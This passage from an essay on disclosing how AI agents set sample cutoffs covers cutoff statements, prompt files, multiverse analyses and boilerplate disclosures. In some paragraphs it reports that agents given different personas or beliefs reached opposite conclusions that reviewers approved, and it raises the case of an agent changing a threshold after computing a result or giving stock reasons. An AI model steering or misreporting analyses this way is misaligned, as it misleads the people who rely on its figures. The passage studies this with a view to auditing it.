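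Internally, the company can reject any percentage in a board paper that lacks the identifier of a stored cutoff statement. A reviewer other than the report's author should open the statement, check the short version against it, and return the paper if the two don't match. This takes a few minutes per figure.

Building the statement into the agent is more reliable, because nobody has to remember to ask for it. The search software already holds most of the values, and the procedure described earlier copies them from the log into a template. Exports should also include the statement by default. If the manager copies the 45 per cent into a slide, the slide should show the short statement or a link to the full one, and removing it should take a deliberate step. She could still type the number by hand, but the missing statement would be noticeable in a company where other figures have one.

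Researchers have already built systems that keep records this way. *Reproducibility and Transparency*, an online guide for economists who use AI, describes one called DAAF. DAAF automatically stores every script, output and decision, and has a mode that reruns a finished analysis to check it. According to the guide, the conversation in which an agent produced an analysis is usually neither saved nor shareable, so without automatic records an auditor may have nothing to examine.

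The evidence from journals gives some support to defaults, since declarations are most common where a publisher or conference provides a place for them. However, that evidence comes from asking people to make declarations. A program that inserts a statement automatically should disclose nearly all the settings it can access.

The supplier decides which settings the software discloses by default. A company that sells an agent has little reason to highlight a weak search, and may display the model's name prominently but omit that nobody has measured recall. The buyer should therefore specify which fields the disclosure must include. Default disclosures also miss anything done outside the software, such as an analyst exporting the messages to a spreadsheet and deleting the calm ones.

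### Prompts and alternative results on a par with code and data

Bertran and colleagues propose a norm that reports of AI-produced analyses include the exact prompts used and results from a range of defensible analyses, as in a multiverse analysis. They want the prompts treated as part of the method, like code and data.

Disclosing the prompts and disclosing the range of results address different problems. In the experiments, changing the persona in the prompt shifted the agents' conclusions even among runs that an auditor had approved, so a reader needs the prompt to know whether someone asked for a particular answer. In the billing example, the prompts would show whether the manager asked for the share of frustrated messages or for evidence that customers are furious. The range of results would show that changing the threshold alone can move the answer from 45 to 15 per cent.

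Bertran and colleagues also suggest using agents to test whether a published method leaves important choices open. An analyst gives the agents the documented specification, lets them make the remaining decisions, and measures how much their results differ. The researchers tried this with the specification from one of the human teams that had studied football referees. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's estimate, and the decisions missing from the document did not change the conclusion. In other studies, a wide spread in results would show which choices the documentation needs to cover.

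A journal could adopt the norm for published work fairly easily, because it already collects files of code and data. An editor can check that a prompt file exists, and a referee can read it for requests that favour one conclusion. Checking that the file is complete would be harder. An analyst who held five conversations could submit the least suspicious one, so the journal would need the original logs. It would also need to decide which alternative analyses are reasonable. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still lack an agreed way to define this set and to prevent authors from picking a favourable one. A journal could reduce that risk by running the agents itself, or by defining the set before it sees any results.

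Some editors doubt that exact prompts are always worth collecting. In *Generative AI in Publishing*, the panellist Hswen argues for reporting the tool, version, prompts, dates and role in detail. Another panellist, Glickman, notes that trying several models and selecting one output can affect the statistical inference. The article concludes more cautiously that an honest summary may inform readers better than an incomplete list of prompts when the work went through many rounds. This is a good reason not to ask people to reconstruct their prompts from memory. It applies less when an agent's software saved every message, because the author can attach the complete file and add a summary.

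### Should every analysis carry the duty?

The main argument for a universal duty to disclose is that nobody knows in advance which figures will matter. A universal rule also stops authors from avoiding disclosure by calling a figure informal.

The argument against requiring disclosure is that most figures never matter, and readers will stop reading long statements if one appears under every figure. *Reproducibility and Transparency* reports that the economist Anton Korinek considers mandatory AI disclosure for journal submissions unnecessary and potentially counterproductive. His objection concerns declarations of AI use, which may tell readers very little. A rule covering every percentage in every company would also be nearly impossible for a public authority to enforce without inspecting private conversations.

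Requiring authors to record the settings for every analysis, but to publish them only for some, would meet most of these concerns. Anyone inside the company who is asked to rely on a figure could request the statement, much as AAPOR's members must supply further details within 30 days of a request. For published findings, and for decisions about people's treatment, benefits or jobs, the author would have to provide the full statement without being asked. The FDA's draft guidance on AI also varies its requirements with the consequences of a wrong decision.

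Someone must still decide which claims are consequential, which means setting another cutoff. Mohapatra and Pruthi would make disclosure mandatory for research tasks that score at least 3.5 in their survey. Proposing new hypotheses qualifies with 3.54, while designing an experiment falls just short. For sample cutoffs, basing the duty on how someone uses the figure would be safer than basing it on which task the AI performed. For example, a company could require a full statement whenever a figure goes to the board or leaves the company.

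### Statements that authors copy without thinking

Authors may treat a compulsory statement as a formality. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph AI disclosure, word for word, in 95 submissions to ICLR 2026. Shared authorship did not explain the repetition, and an AI-text detector flagged the statement as AI-generated. The statement would have passed a checklist of the details their survey respondents expected, including a declaration of responsibility.

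The statement may still have been true of many of those papers, since it described help with grammar and style, which is what most authors disclose. But a reader can't learn much about a particular paper from text that fits 95 of them. Mohapatra and Pruthi suspect that such disclosures are performative, meaning that authors include them to comply with a policy, not to inform readers. They propose a standard template, which would make the statements more complete but could also make them easier to copy.

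Copying is less of a danger in the parts of a cutoff statement that software fills in than in the explanations. A statement that gives a threshold of 0.70, 1,200 messages and a checksum describes one search, so a program could detect the mismatch if it appeared under another analysis. But an agent might give "to balance precision and recall" as its reason for every threshold it sets. The template should therefore ask what the agent had seen when it set the value, which someone can check against the log.

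Standard wording also makes disclosures easier to count and search. The engineering study could count declarations in a large collection of articles partly because many used a standard sentence. Standard fields would similarly let a company search its reports for analyses in which the agent changed the threshold after calculating a percentage. Reviewers can use even a carelessly completed form to find the cases that need attention.

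### Credibility that a statement has not earned

A detailed statement may also make a weak figure look sound. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers judged research summaries. Without a disclosure, readers speculated about whether AI had written the text. A disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust, although it contained no evidence that the research was correct. A study by Miao and colleagues is closer to the case of a cutoff. Most of its reviewers approved accurate descriptions of analyses that agents with opposite beliefs had chosen from 100 attempts.

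Disclosure does not always help the author. In the same experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, readers rated summaries lowest for quality and trust when they were labelled as entirely written by AI, and highest for clarity when they were labelled as human-written and AI-edited. Readers evidently responded to what the label disclosed as well as to its presence. He and Bu suggest that authors may stay silent because they fear harsher reviews or damage to their reputation.

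These findings are about who wrote a text, so they are only indirect evidence about sample cutoffs. An experiment could show managers the same percentage with no statement, with a complete statement that reveals a weakness, or with an equally long statement that leaves the weakness out. It could then ask how much they trust the figure. If both statements raised trust equally, readers would be responding to the length. A company that found this among its own managers could put the weakness in the same sentence as the percentage: "45 per cent of the 400 messages most similar to a complaint express frustration, and nobody has checked how many billing messages the search missed."

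Voluntary disclosure gives an advantage to people who disclose less. An analyst who admits to trying three thresholds looks less reliable than a colleague who also tried three and reports only one. When the software lists every attempt for both, a manager can see that they did the same thing.
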